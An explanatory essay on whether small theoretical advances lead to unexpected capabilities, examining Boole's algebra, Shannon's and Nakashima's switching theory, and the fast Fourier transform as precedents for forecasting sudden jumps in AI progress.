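# Do small theoretical advances lead to unexpected capabilities? The history of technology and its use in forecasting AI

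## What is claimed, and what the words mean

In 1847 the English mathematician George Boole published an algebra of logic, which treats "and", "or" and "not" as operations on symbols. For about ninety years nobody found a practical use for it. Then in 1937 Claude Shannon, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that the same algebra describes circuits of electrical switches. Engineers later built digital computers from such circuits, so Boole's abstract mathematics led to a technology he had not foreseen.

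Newport writes in *The Bit Player Who Changed the World* that Boole's algebra was "a somewhat obscure branch of philosophy" until Shannon applied it. *How Aristotle Created the Computer*, an essay on the website of the venture-capital firm a16z, treats Shannon's realisation that Boole's system maps directly onto circuits as the decisive moment, because engineers until then had no systematic theory of circuits. The story of Shannon and Boole has become a standard example of the idea that a small theoretical advance can open up capabilities nobody foresaw. A theoretical advance here means a new idea, theorem, algorithm or mathematical model that somebody can write down before any device uses it. A capability is something a technology can do, at a stated level of performance and cost.

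Writers on AI care about such cases because they might indicate how much warning people would get before a major advance. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least at human level in every cognitive domain. People can see AGI approaching if progress comes in small steps, but watching may not help much if it needs one more idea like Boole's. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) describes the possibility that a single hard-to-predict discovery in mathematics, neuroscience or computer science, which costs almost nothing to put into practice, promptly turns existing technology into AGI. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* has a blunter version, in which one insight takes AI from "mere brute-force pattern matchers" to "true intelligence".

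Levin and Maas would find this surprising. The precedents they consider most comparable, such as the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and the Human Genome Project, all succeeded through large-scale engineering. But their list includes only megaprojects, so this pattern was almost inevitable.

### Four claims

People use the Boole story to support at least four different claims, and it helps to give each a name.

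1. The existence claim: some small theoretical advance has enabled a capability that few people expected.
2. The frequency claim: this happens often.
3. The single-ingredient claim: one added element can explain a jump in capability, the rest being already in place.
4. The forecasting claim: people who forecast AI should therefore allow for sudden jumps.

The existence claim seems safe to grant, because it needs only one good case and there are several, even if Boole's turns out to be a poor one. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, lists sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier: wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The bat and the suitcase are hardly theory, but people wrote down the principles of Bitcoin and the chain reaction before any working system existed.

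Accepting the existence claim doesn't commit anyone to the frequency claim. Suppose that nineteenth-century mathematicians produced ten thousand pieces of work about as modest as Boole's, and that only one led to a technology nobody expected. Then the existence claim is true and the frequency claim is false. Famous cases can't tell us whether this is what happened, because work that led nowhere doesn't become famous. Byrnes, who wants readers to take sudden breakthroughs seriously, concedes that they are "rather rare" where there is a lot of money to be made. A commenter in the discussion of *Maybe a slight tweak to the LLM architecture* similarly says that AI might have a moment like the invention of the laser or the telegraph, but that most technologies never do.

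The single-ingredient claim doesn't follow either. An advance can help produce a capability while a dozen other things contribute just as much. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that most breakthroughs in computer science required several conditions to be met at once. Her example is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical computer, the analytical engine, in the nineteenth century. He never built it, in part because he had trouble making parts precisely enough. Others rediscovered several of its principles a century later, when they had the tools to show that the ideas worked. Boole's case is also hard to call a jump, because it took ninety years.

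The forecasting claim needs some estimate of how often jumps happen and a reason to think AI resembles the technologies in which they happened. A single success story can't provide either. The claim also needs the jumps to be sudden, and surprising developments are often slow. The French AI safety centre CeSIA makes a related distinction between the continuity of progress (whether it is smooth and predictable or comes in unexpected jumps) and its speed. Progress can be fast and continuous, or slow with breaks in it.

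A forecaster can expect breakthroughs to keep coming and still predict progress without jumps. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists landmark discoveries that led to today's AI and asks how long the next one will take. He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, under which a wait that has already lasted some number of years should last about as many again. The network design behind current language models appeared nine years ago, so he expects about nine more years before an advance of that size, with a one-in-four chance that it arrives within three. He still concludes that forecasters should keep extrapolating the present trend, because a new approach would most likely pick up where the old one stalled and continue at the same rate.

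The results of such exercises depend heavily on who picks the landmarks. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber (2006) took Babbage's designs of the 1830s, Kurt Gödel's 1931 work on the limits of proof and the World Wide Web in 1990, noticed that the gaps roughly halved each time, and extrapolated to a radical change by 2015. The design Alexander has in mind dates from 2017, so the prediction could be called a near miss or a plain miss, depending on what counts as radical.

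Someone can also expect a sudden breakthrough in AI while thinking that such breakthroughs are rare in general, as Byrnes does. He takes the human brain as proof that an undiscovered and much better learning algorithm exists, so his main argument doesn't depend on any of the historical examples in this debate.

### "Minor", "enable" and "unexpected"

Three words in the existence claim have several meanings each, and people slide between them.

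An advance can be *minor* because it is short to state. Shannon, for example, set out his correspondence between circuits and logic in a simple chart, as a16z recounts. Or it can be minor because people ignored it when it came out, as biologists largely ignored Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on inheritance in peas until 1900. Or it can be minor because it brought little measurable benefit when first tried. A new way of training an AI system that saves two percent of the computation in its first test would be minor in this sense, regardless of its later effects.

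Boole's algebra fits some of these meanings but not others. Its rules are brief, and for decades it had no measurable effect on industry. The same a16z essay begins by saying that mathematical logic at first seemed "a hopelessly abstract subject with no conceivable applications". But mathematicians did not ignore it. Logic became one of their most active fields in the years after Boole, and Bertrand Russell credited Boole's later book, the *Laws of Thought*, with the discovery of pure mathematics. So the argument that everyone may be overlooking the next Boole because everyone overlooked the first has a false premise, at least if "overlooked" means that specialists paid no attention. Ideas that are brief to state can also be hard to find, and Byrnes points out that many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work.

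*Enable* causes the most confusion because it can mean three things. In the strongest sense, an advance enables a capability if the capability is impossible without it. Precise metal parts were necessary for Babbage's engine, but not for computers in general, since later engineers used electrical components instead. It is common for an advance to be necessary for one route to a capability but not for others. In a second sense, the advance was sufficient given everything else that existed. Wheels were enough to produce the rolling suitcase in a world that already had suitcases and smooth floors. In the weakest sense, the advance only made the capability arrive sooner. Mulcahy notes in *The Bicentennial of George Boole* that Victor Shestakov at Moscow State University proposed using Boolean logic to design switching circuits in 1935, two years before Shannon did. Since two people arrived at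 the idea independently and so close together, it is at least plausible that either one only hastened what was coming.

The single-ingredient claim requires the second of these meanings, that the advance was sufficient given the other things it needed, and it also requires those things to have been in place already. They are the advance's complements, and each may be a component, a material, a body of data, a skill or a market without which the advance has little effect. If the complements arrived at the same time as the advance, or years later, then crediting the jump to the advance alone is an arbitrary choice among the things that produced it.

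A capability can be *unexpected* in two senses. In the weaker sense, the person who made the theoretical advance did not foresee it. According to Scientific American's *The Bicentennial of George Boole*, Boole wanted to explain the logic of human thought, so he did not foresee the use of his work in telephone relays and computers. Many capabilities are unexpected in this sense, since few people foresee how their work will be used a century later. In the stronger sense, experts at the time do not foresee a capability that is about to arrive, as when leading physicists call a device impossible a year before somebody builds it. This is much more worrying for anyone who relies on experts for warning.

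In the remaining sense, a capability is unexpected if it lies well above the earlier trend on some measure, whatever anyone predicted. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) calls such a jump a discontinuity and measures it by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. For instance, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of a bit over five years in the ratings of chess programs in 2007. In a clarification reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts says she means one system doing much better than the system before it, not a sudden improvement partway through the training of a single system.

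Nuclear weapons show why the last two senses need to be kept separate. AI Impacts counts them as a discontinuity in explosive power per unit of mass, though not obviously in cost-effectiveness. But Levin and Maas observe that the scientific roadmap to a bomb was clear by 1942, so the people working from it were not surprised by what they built. A forecaster with access to those people would have had years of notice of a very large jump that no one could have predicted from a chart of past explosives alone.

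### Terms from AI

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes on examples during training. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the text so far. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with one another and over time. A benchmark score is evidence about a capability, but it can mislead, for example when the questions were in the model's training data.

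*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Levin and Maas cite an estimate that GPT-3's training compute cost $12 million. Developers improve models partly by *scaling*, which means adding parameters, data and training compute to much the same design. They also improve them through *algorithmic progress*, which means finding methods that get more performance from the same compute. The size of such an improvement can be expressed as a *compute-equivalent gain*. A new method that reaches the old score with half the training compute has a gain of a factor of two.

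The best-known example of algorithmic progress is the transformer, the 2017 network design that Alexander's forecast depends on. It replaced an older design, the LSTM, for most language modelling. Byrnes points to a plot of performance against compute in which the two designs follow different curves. The gain from a method may also change with scale. An improvement of 2% on a small model could become much larger on a large one, or vanish, which is one reason it is hard to judge an advance that looks minor in its first test.

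According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the central disagreement in AGI forecasting is arguably whether scaling will keep producing gains, and whether those gains will be enough for general intelligence. People who think they won't be enough have to say what else is needed, and much of what they say falls under two nicknames.

### Secret sauce and missing gear

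The *secret sauce* view is that one large insight, like the invention of the engine, would supply most of general intelligence. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, an entry in a wiki on AI safety, describes this view as a cluster of beliefs: that AI progress comes in a small number of big chunks, that intelligence is in some sense simple, and that people could understand its core if they found it. A *missing gear* is a small last piece that makes an otherwise complete system work, such as the spark plugs in a car that has everything else. The companion entry, *Missing gear for intelligence*, stresses that the piece need not be a conceptual breakthrough and might be a design tweak.

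Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, has applied the second image to human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA but differ enormously in what they achieve, which he says suggests "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added" (quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*). The wiki's author finds him ambiguous between the two views, since elsewhere he writes as though deep insights into the architecture of minds are what matter. Yudkowsky has also pointed out a flaw in the image, which is that evolution cannot literally leave out a gear. A machine can be missing a gear only if somebody designed it to have one, whereas each of our ancestors had to function as it was. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, makes the similar but more general objection that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to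 make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first.

A missing gear produces a jump in capability by definition, but a secret sauce might not. Researchers could find the great insight early and then wait for computers fast enough to run it cheaply, in which case capability would rise with the hardware. AI Impacts raises the possibility that current techniques are already the simple algorithm and need only more hardware and adjustment.

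Byrnes holds a strong form of the secret sauce view. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and guesses that with it a single consumer graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. A weaker and more common view is that large advances are still to come. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting on a new architecture that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, takes this as an admission that scaling has failed, but in the quoted words Altman bets only that a better design exists. An advance could be as large as the transformer without supplying most of general intelligence.

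Bakshi (2026), a lawyer, rejects both views. The preprint *What General Intelligence Requires* lists twenty-three constraints on general intelligence and argues that progress on one does not carry over to the rest, so no single advance could be enough. This is a philosophical argument about levels of description, and it would need measurements of actual systems to be persuasive.

Boole and Shannon are harder to place in this scheme than the popular story suggests. Admirers of Boole tend to describe something like a secret sauce, a deep insight that led to the computer. The claim that a *small* advance led to it fits the missing gear better, but that claim depends heavily on how close to complete the machine was in 1937. According to University College Cork, the relays in Shannon's circuits soon gave way to much faster vacuum tubes, then to transistors and finally to microchips, and none of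 those replacements came out of the algebra.

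## Boolean algebra and the digital computer

### What Boole did, and what others changed

Boole was a largely self-taught schoolmaster in Lincoln when he published *The Mathematical Analysis of Logic* in 1847. A public quarrel between the logicians Augustus De Morgan and Sir William Hamilton had drawn him into the subject. He argued that logic is a kind of algebra, and set out the argument again at greater length in the *Laws of Thought* in 1854.

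In Boole's system a letter can stand for a class of things. If x stands for white things and y for sheep, then xy stands for white sheep, which you get by picking out the sheep and then the white ones among them. The order makes no difference, so xy = yx, as with numbers. But picking out the white things a second time changes nothing, so x·x = x. Among ordinary numbers, only 0 and 1 obey that rule. Boole concluded in 1854 that the algebra of logic is ordinary algebra with every letter restricted to those two values. For classes, 1 means everything under discussion, 0 means nothing, and 1 − x means everything that isn't x. For statements, 1 means true and 0 means false.

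Reasoning then becomes calculation. If x is the class of men and y the class of mortals, "All men are mortal" becomes x = xy, because the men are the same class as the mortal men. If all mortals are fallible, then y = yz, where z is the class of fallible beings. Substituting gives x = xy = xyz = xz, so all men are fallible. Boole meant this as a study of human thought and did not propose a machine. University College Cork notes that he extended the method to probability in the 1854 book.

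Boole's original algebra differed slightly from today's. He allowed x + y only where the two classes have no members in common, so x + x had no meaning. In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote to him to argue that x + x is simply x, since anything that is "either a sheep or a sheep" is a sheep, but Boole refused to accept this. Jevons published his own version in 1864, the year Boole died, and the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce and the German mathematician Ernst Schröder also adopted an addition that lets the classes overlap. In 1869 Jevons built a "logic piano", a machine with a keyboard that worked out what follows from a set of premises, but nobody found much use for it. Logicians kept simplifying the algebra, and *Less is more in the Fifties* (de Mol, Bullynck and Daylight, 2017) recounts that by 1913 Henry Sheffer had shown that a single operation is enough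 to build all of it.

Jevons's change affects who deserves credit for what came later. In *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, Shannon (1938) lists the rules his method depends on and notes that only one, 1 + 1 = 1, differs from ordinary arithmetic. He says this rule makes great simplifications possible, and it is a case of the rule that Boole rejected. Shannon names Boole as the originator of the algebra but refers readers to later authors (Louis Couturat, A. N. Whitehead and E. V. Huntington) for the mathematics. The theory that reached engineers in the 1930s was therefore the work of several people over some decades, and describing it as one small advance made in 1847 is a bit generous.

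### From logic to switches

The idea of connecting the algebra to electricity came much sooner than the popular story suggests. In December 1886 Peirce wrote to his former student Allan Marquand, who had built a mechanical logic machine, and suggested using electricity. Peirce sketched two circuits. In one, the switches follow each other along a single wire, so current flows only if all of them are closed, which matches "and". In the other, the switches sit on separate branches, so current flows if any of them is closed, which matches "or". Peirce thus had the essential correspondence thirty-nine years after Boole's first book. In 1910 the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, reviewing a Russian translation of Couturat's book, suggested that the algebra might help people design telephone exchanges. Shannon later cited the same book. Neither suggestion seems to have led to any circuits.

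The main change between 1886 and the 1930s was in the telephone system. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens or closes, so one electrical signal can control another. According to *Mr. Akira Nakashima and Switching Theory*, a note by the Institute of Electrical Engineers of Japan, telephone exchanges came to contain so many relays in the twentieth century that engineers needed an efficient way to design the circuits. They didn't have one. The IPSJ Computer Museum, an online museum of Japan's Information Processing Society, describes relay design then as a matter of inspiration and says the industry saw the engineers who did it as temperamental artists.

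Akira Nakashima, of the Nippon Electric Company (NEC) in Tokyo, was one of these engineers. He collected circuits that his predecessors had designed and looked for common patterns. He then treated each relay contact as an impedance (a measure of how strongly something opposes a current) with only two possible values, zero when the contact was closed and infinity when it was open. He wrote A + B for two contacts in series (one after the other) and A × B for two in parallel (on separate branches). *History of Research on Switching Theory in Japan* (Yamada, 2004) dates Nakashima's first papers to 1934, a lecture on the theory to September 1935, and an algebraic design method, published with his colleague Masao Hanzawa, to 1936.

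It appears that Nakashima did not get his algebra from Boole, which matters a good deal for the claim that Boole's work made the computer possible. The IPSJ Computer Museum reports that he realised only several years later that his algebra was Boolean, and IEEJ likewise says that Nakashima and Hanzawa discovered the match while looking into the mathematical background of a theory they already had. Both are short retrospective accounts from Japanese engineering bodies, which have some interest in his originality. Yamada mentions that the 1935 lecture included "de Morgan's theorem", a standard result in logic, so Nakashima might already have been reading logicians. More likely, the name is the historian's label for a rule that Nakashima had found in circuits.

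His route also makes the story easy to believe, because the strange rules of Boolean algebra are obvious when applied to switches. Two contacts of the same relay in series open and close together, so they behave like one contact. A telephone engineer could therefore see from the wiring that A + A = A, the rule over which Jevons and Boole disagreed.

Victor Shestakov found the same correspondence in Moscow. The previous section dated his proposal to 1935, but that date rests on the later testimony of Soviet colleagues. He defended his thesis in 1938 and published the result only in 1941. His work shows that people other than Shannon could make the connection, but since he was trained as a logician, it does not show that anyone could have made it without Boole's algebra.

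Shannon had learned of Boole's work in a class at the University of Michigan, according to the Bentley Historical Library's *The Elegant Philosophy of Ones and Zeros*. He submitted his master's thesis to MIT on 10 August 1937 (History of Information) and published a shorter version the next year. Sugimoto (2010), in *Making Computers Logical*, thinks Shannon could hardly have known of Nakashima's papers, whose first English abstracts came out in February 1938. She concludes that people in different places were studying the question at about the same time. This pattern is common in the history of invention, and a later section discusses it.

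### Two circuits

Two small examples show how the algebra helped designers. They follow the modern convention, which the American Institute of Mathematics' *The Algebra of Electrical Circuits* also uses: 1 means a switch is closed and current can flow, 0 means it is open, multiplication means series ("and"), and addition means parallel ("or"). A′ is a contact on relay A that closes when the relay's other contacts open, and vice versa.

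Suppose that a lamp should light when relays A and B are both on, or when A and C are both on. The direct translation is AB + AC. It has two branches, one with contacts from A and B and the other with contacts from A and C, so it uses four contacts. But

AB + AC = A(B + C)

just as in school algebra, and the right-hand side describes a circuit with one contact from A, followed by a fork with B on one side and C on the other. It lights the lamp in exactly the same cases with three contacts instead of four. An engineer could easily spot this saving without any algebra. In a circuit with dozens of contacts the savings are much harder to see, and there a set of rules for finding them is useful.

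In a larger example, Shannon starts with an expression of thirteen letters, each standing for one contact, and reduces it to six in a few lines of algebra.

The other example is addition. Computers write numbers in binary, using only the digits 0 and 1. Adding two binary digits A and B gives a sum digit and a digit to carry into the next column:

| A | B | Sum | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
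| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The carry is 1 only when both digits are 1, so its formula is AB, which means two contacts in series. The sum is 1 in two rows. The row with A = 1 and B = 0 gives the term AB′, and the row with A = 0 and B = 1 gives A′B. The sum is therefore AB′ + A′B, a circuit with two branches of two contacts each. Anyone can turn any table like this into a circuit by following the same steps. Every later column has a third digit to add, the carry from the column before. The sum is then 1 when one or three of the digits are 1, and the carry is 1 when two or three are. Shannon ends his paper with a relay circuit that adds numbers of any length this way.

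Boole had written the formula for the sum in 1854, as x(1 − y) + y(1 − x). He used it to describe things that belong to one of two classes but not both.

Readers who look up Shannon's paper will find everything reversed. Shannon wrote 0 for a closed circuit and 1 for an open one, because his number measures how far a circuit hinders the current. Addition then means series and multiplication means parallel, as it did for Nakashima. He gave two reasons, that sums are easier to manipulate than products, and that "hindrance" defined in this way resembles impedance, which engineers already knew how to handle. In his notation the lamp circuit becomes

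(A + B)(A + C) = A + BC

which is false for ordinary numbers. (If all three letters equal 1, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2.) Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the Engineer’s Mind-Set to Boolean*, traces the modern convention to a suggestion that the physicist Douglas Hartree made in 1949.

### How slowly engineers took it up

Most short accounts treat Shannon's thesis as an immediate turning point. The Mathematical Association of America describes a paper that "went on to revolutionize the study of switches and relays", and History of Information calls the thesis the theoretical basis of the electronics and computer industries. Herman Goldstine, who had helped run the project that built ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, wrote in 1972 that the paper helped to turn digital circuit design "from an art to a science". None of these remarks includes a date for the change,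 so readers can easily assume it happened at once.

Bullynck went through the papers, technical reports and patents of the time and found that engineers could at first use Shannon's algebra in only a few situations, where they still had to combine it with other techniques and their own know-how. It became generally useful only after they had created standard situations that it fitted. An earlier draft of the same study, *The engineer's "peculiar sort of frustration" with Shannon's Boolean algebra*, puts the delay at about a decade.

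Shannon's own paper shows part of the difficulty. One of his examples is a relay that should operate when one, three or four out of four other relays are on. Boolean simplification reduces the circuit to 20 contacts. Shannon then uses a different method, which relies on the four relays being interchangeable, and gets 15. A geometric trick, which turns the circuit diagram inside out, brings it to 14, six fewer than the algebra alone achieved.

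However, Boolean formulas directly describe only circuits made of series and parallel connections, and the circuit with the fewest contacts is often of another kind. One example is the "bridge", in which a wire with a contact on it joins the middles of two branches, so current can flow through that contact in either direction. Shannon's bridge has five contacts, while a circuit built from the simplest formula he gives for it needs eight.

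de Mol and colleagues add several practical obstacles. Engineers disagreed about what "simplest" meant. Shannon himself later explained that a designer might want the fewest switching elements, or the fewest relay springs, or the springs spread as evenly as possible over the relays, and these aims can call for different circuits. Some components, such as wave filters, did not translate into symbols at all. And the purpose of a large machine was often too complicated to write down as a list of conditions.

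The number of possible circuits was also an obstacle. Shannon proved that there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions of n switches, which is 16 for two switches, 65,536 for four and more than four billion for five. In 1952 Edward Moore, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories (the research arm of the American telephone company), published a table of the most economical relay circuit for every function of up to four variables. At about the same time, he and Shannon designed a machine that checked relay circuits and looked for contacts to remove. In 1953 Maurice Karnaugh published a way to simplify formulas by eye on a small grid, which students still learn. The need for these methods in the early 1950s suggests that the 1938 paper had not solved the problem of simplifying circuits.

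The evidence for a slow start has gaps. Bullynck covers mainly Bell Labs, MIT and Harvard, and he did not use engineers' notebooks, so he could have missed early use that was never published. But his account is based on documents from the period, while the claims of a quick revolution come mostly from tributes written long afterwards. Goldstine may still be right that design went from an art to a science, if the change happened around 1950.

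### Computers built without it

Several early computers owed little or nothing to Shannon's algebra. Sugimoto finds that few people who worked on computing machinery in the 1940s referred to his paper, except at Bell Labs. The paper was about circuits for telephony and control, and most computer builders seem to have regarded it that way. Sugimoto leaves the detailed evidence to another study, and engineers can use an idea without citing it. But the design of the machines also suggests that Shannon's algebra had little influence on them.

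Howard Aiken proposed the Harvard Mark I in 1937, before Shannon's paper appeared, and it was running by 1944. It did its arithmetic in decimal, on rotating counter wheels. ENIAC, finished in 1945, used some 18,000 vacuum tubes but also worked in decimal. It stored each digit in a ring of ten electronic stages and added by counting pulses around the ring. Its engineers needed circuits that responded only when two signals arrived together, which is "and" in Boole's terms. But physicists had been building such circuits without Boolean algebra since about 1930, to detect cosmic rays that passed through several counters at once.

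The evidence from Bell Labs is more mixed. George Stibitz's team completed a relay machine, the Complex Number Calculator, in 1939. De Mol and colleagues report that Bell engineers developed Shannon's techniques further in the 1940s, partly for the series of relay calculators that Stibitz conceived, so the later machines in that series probably benefited from them.

The belief that computers grew out of Shannon's paper may owe a lot to Edmund Berkeley, an actuary at the Prudential insurance company who had been enthusiastic about symbolic logic since his student days. Sugimoto argues that Berkeley's writing helped to form this belief. His *Giant Brains* (1949), which sold more than 15,000 copies in nine years, described the large calculating machines of the day and gave a chapter to a much smaller one. Two Harvard students, Theodore Kalin and William Burkhart, had built it in 1947 after reading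 Shannon. With 85 relays, it could test a complicated statement in all 128 combinations of seven conditions in a minute and a quarter. It did no arithmetic, and it was the only machine in the book built for logical reasoning. Even Berkeley conceded in 1949 that applications of symbolic logic to mechanical brains "have not yet gone very far".

### What else computers needed

Berkeley also took part in an episode that shows how little the algebra could do by itself. In September 1941 he invited Shannon, Stibitz and other Bell engineers to Prudential to discuss whether a relay computer could do the company's calculations. The meeting brought together the theory's author, an experienced builder of relay calculators and a willing customer. Sugimoto writes that they parted with good prospects, but the government then called Stibitz away to war research and the Bell department that built circuits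 switched to defence work. A second meeting in 1945 also failed, because Bell Labs did not want to pay for projects unrelated to telephony. In 1947 Prudential turned to J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had designed ENIAC, for one of their UNIVAC computers.

*Switching devices* were the first complement to arrive. Relays existed by the 1830s, before Boole's first book, and vacuum tubes from the first decade of the twentieth century. A computer could be built from relays, but it would be slow. Tubes switched perhaps a thousand times faster, but they burned out so often that many engineers doubted a machine with thousands of them would run for long, until ENIAC did.

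*Memory* came later. The circuits in the two examples above have none, since their output depends only on the present input. Relays and tubes can hold a digit if their output feeds back into their input, and Shannon gives the equation for a relay that locks itself on in this way. But storing thousands of numbers like this was too expensive. In the 1940s, engineers learned to store digits cheaply, as sound pulses circulating in tubes of mercury or as spots of charge on a cathode-ray screen. When Alan Turing designed the ACE computer in England after the war, a large, fast memory was his first priority, as de Mol and colleagues note, and he wanted everything else to be as simple as possible.

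A *stored-program* computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so it can change tasks without being rewired. John von Neumann described such a design in 1945, in a draft report on EDVAC, a successor to ENIAC, and a small experimental machine in Manchester first ran a stored program in 1948. The idea doesn't follow from Boolean algebra. Logic did influence the EDVAC report, but partly through biology. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of nerve cells as logical formulas in 1943, and according to de Mol and colleagues, von Neumann used their paper to work out how the machine's units related to one another.

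*Money* came largely from the war. The US Army paid for ENIAC because it needed firing tables for its guns faster than people with desk calculators could produce them. Bell's reluctance to build calculators at its own expense suggests that funding would have come more slowly in peacetime, although Prudential's interest shows that there would still have been a market.

The digital computer depended on several developments that arrived at different times, so its history doesn't fit a story about one missing piece. In 1847 hardly anybody had a switching circuit complicated enough to need an algebra. In 1937 the algebra and the relays were available, but cheap memory, the stored program and the funding were not. Boole's idea was not obscure during those ninety years, and people thought of applying it to electricity at least twice. Three people made the connection within about four years once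 telephone circuits became too complicated to design by instinct.

### Did Boole or Shannon enable the computer?

The previous section distinguished three meanings of "enable": the advance was necessary for the capability, it was sufficient given everything else that existed, or it only made the capability arrive sooner.

The Harvard Mark I and ENIAC worked without Boole's algebra, so computers didn't need it. It is harder to say whether systematic circuit design did. Any correct set of rules for two-position switches will agree with Boolean algebra, so engineers could not have avoided the mathematics for long. But they could have found it without Boole, as Nakashima apparently did. They could also have used ordinary arithmetic. If A and B are always 0 or 1, then 1 − A gives "not A", AB gives "A and B", and A + B − AB gives "A or B". Aiken's laboratory at Harvard designed circuits in roughly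 this way in a 1951 report. *Early Work in Switching Theory and Logic Design in USSR* (Stanković, Astola and colleagues, 2016) discusses this method under the heading "Arithmetic Approach".

A better argument for Boole's importance rests on mathematical logic. Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, in which he imagined a single machine that could carry out any computation, answered a question from that field. If Boole helped to found the field, then perhaps Turing's paper would not have been written without him. However, de Mol and colleagues list algebraic logic as only one of several lines of research that produced modern logic, alongside set theory and the work of Gottlob Frege and Giuseppe Peano, which had other origins. They also judge that Turing's paper had only a limited effect on the first computers, and that computer scientists adopted his machine as their model of a general-purpose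 computer in the late 1950s. So Boole contributed to the later science of computing through logic, but this argument doesn't show that his work was necessary for building computers.

Shannon's application of Boolean algebra to switching circuits wasn't necessary either. Nakashima and Hanzawa had published an algebraic method for designing such circuits the year before he submitted his thesis, and Shestakov found the same correspondence between the algebra and circuits on his own.

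Neither advance was sufficient for computers, because too much else was still missing in 1937. Shannon's paper was sufficient for a much narrower capability, simplifying series-parallel relay circuits by rule. Engineers already had the relays, the circuits and a reason to save contacts, so they could use the method as soon as they read the paper. This is probably the best example in this history of a small theoretical step with an immediate practical result. But the result was a modest improvement in the design of telephone equipment, so it is not a precedent for a sudden leap in technology.

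Both advances could still plausibly have made things happen sooner. Boole and his successors gave Shannon a finished set of theorems that he would otherwise have had to work out. Nakashima took about two years to get from his first papers to an algebraic method, which gives some idea of how much time that saved. Without Shannon, American engineers might have learned the method from Nakashima's English abstracts, which came out six months after Shannon submitted his thesis, or from Nakashima himself, who according to Sugimoto spent 1939 to 1940 at Bell Labs. They might also have ignored him, and the war would soon have cut off contact with Japan. It seems more likely that design methods would have been delayed by a few years than by decades. The first computers would probably have arrived at about the same time, since most of their builders made little use of the algebra, and the effect would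 have shown up mainly in the machines of the 1950s.

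## Other theories that found a use late, and how typical they are

Boole's work was not unusual in going ninety years without a practical use. Other mathematics has gone decades or centuries without one. Three well-known examples are a shortcut for analysing signals, a theorem about remainders, and a formula for finding what is inside an object from the shadows it casts. In all three, it is clearer than in Boole's case that the old mathematics describes what the later technology does, but much less clear that the technology came from the mathematics.

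### The fast Fourier transform

Any signal, such as a sound or the record of an earthquake, is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The Fourier transform works out how strong each wave is. A computer calculates N wave strengths from N samples of the signal, taken at regular intervals. The direct method multiplies each sample by a constant for each frequency, which takes N × N multiplications, or 1,048,576 for 1,024 samples.

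Around 1805 the German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss found a way to avoid most of this work. The simplest version of the idea splits the samples into the even-numbered and the odd-numbered ones and transforms each half separately. Call the results E(k) and O(k). The full transform is then

X(k) = E(k) + Wᵏ · O(k)

X(k + N/2) = E(k) − Wᵏ · O(k)

where Wᵏ is a known constant. Both lines contain the same product, so one multiplication serves for two answers. Two transforms of 512 samples take 2 × 512² = 524,288 multiplications and joining them takes 512 more, so a single split roughly halves the work. But nothing stops a programmer from splitting the halves again, and then the quarters, down to single samples. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, this takes ten rounds with 512 multiplications in each. The total is 5,120, about 205 times fewer than the direct method needs.

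Gauss devised the fast Fourier transform to fit curves to a handful of observations of asteroids, but he never published it. It appeared in Latin in his collected works in 1866. James Cooley of IBM and the statistician John Tukey made the method famous with a paper in 1965, 160 years after Gauss found it.

Cooley (1987) writes in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm* that people published and used such methods for the 150 years in between without thinking them particularly important. G. C. Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos described the splitting trick in 1942 and reported that their hand calculations took 10 minutes for 8 coefficients, 25 for 16, 60 for 32 and 140 for 64. With the direct method, doubling the number of coefficients quadruples the work, so 64 would have taken more than ten hours. But Danielson and Lanczos valued the trick as much for catching errors as for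 saving time. They remarked that one could apply it "twice or three times" if desired, and someone with a desk calculator had little reason to apply it more times than that.

Two complementary technologies changed this. Electronic computers could transform thousands of samples, and analog-to-digital converters, which turn a varying voltage into numbers, could produce several hundred thousand samples a second. The physicist Richard Garwin also had an urgent problem to solve, which was how to detect Soviet nuclear tests from seismic records, because the Soviet Union would not allow inspections. He heard of the method from Tukey at a meeting of President Kennedy's science advisers and took it to IBM, where he kept telephoning Cooley until Cooley had written a program.

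The fast method made it possible to process long signals digitally. Janine Connes, who worked with her astronomer husband's instruments, used it to compute the infrared spectra of planets from records of about 512,000 measurements each. Cooley estimates that it made her calculation about 12,800 times faster. Thomas Stockham at MIT used the method to clean up old recordings of the tenor Enrico Caruso. Cooley, who wrote the program, admits that he didn't see the job's significance at first and gave it a lower priority than his own research. The capability was therefore unexpected to him, although Garwin, who needed the program, had foreseen it before the program existed.

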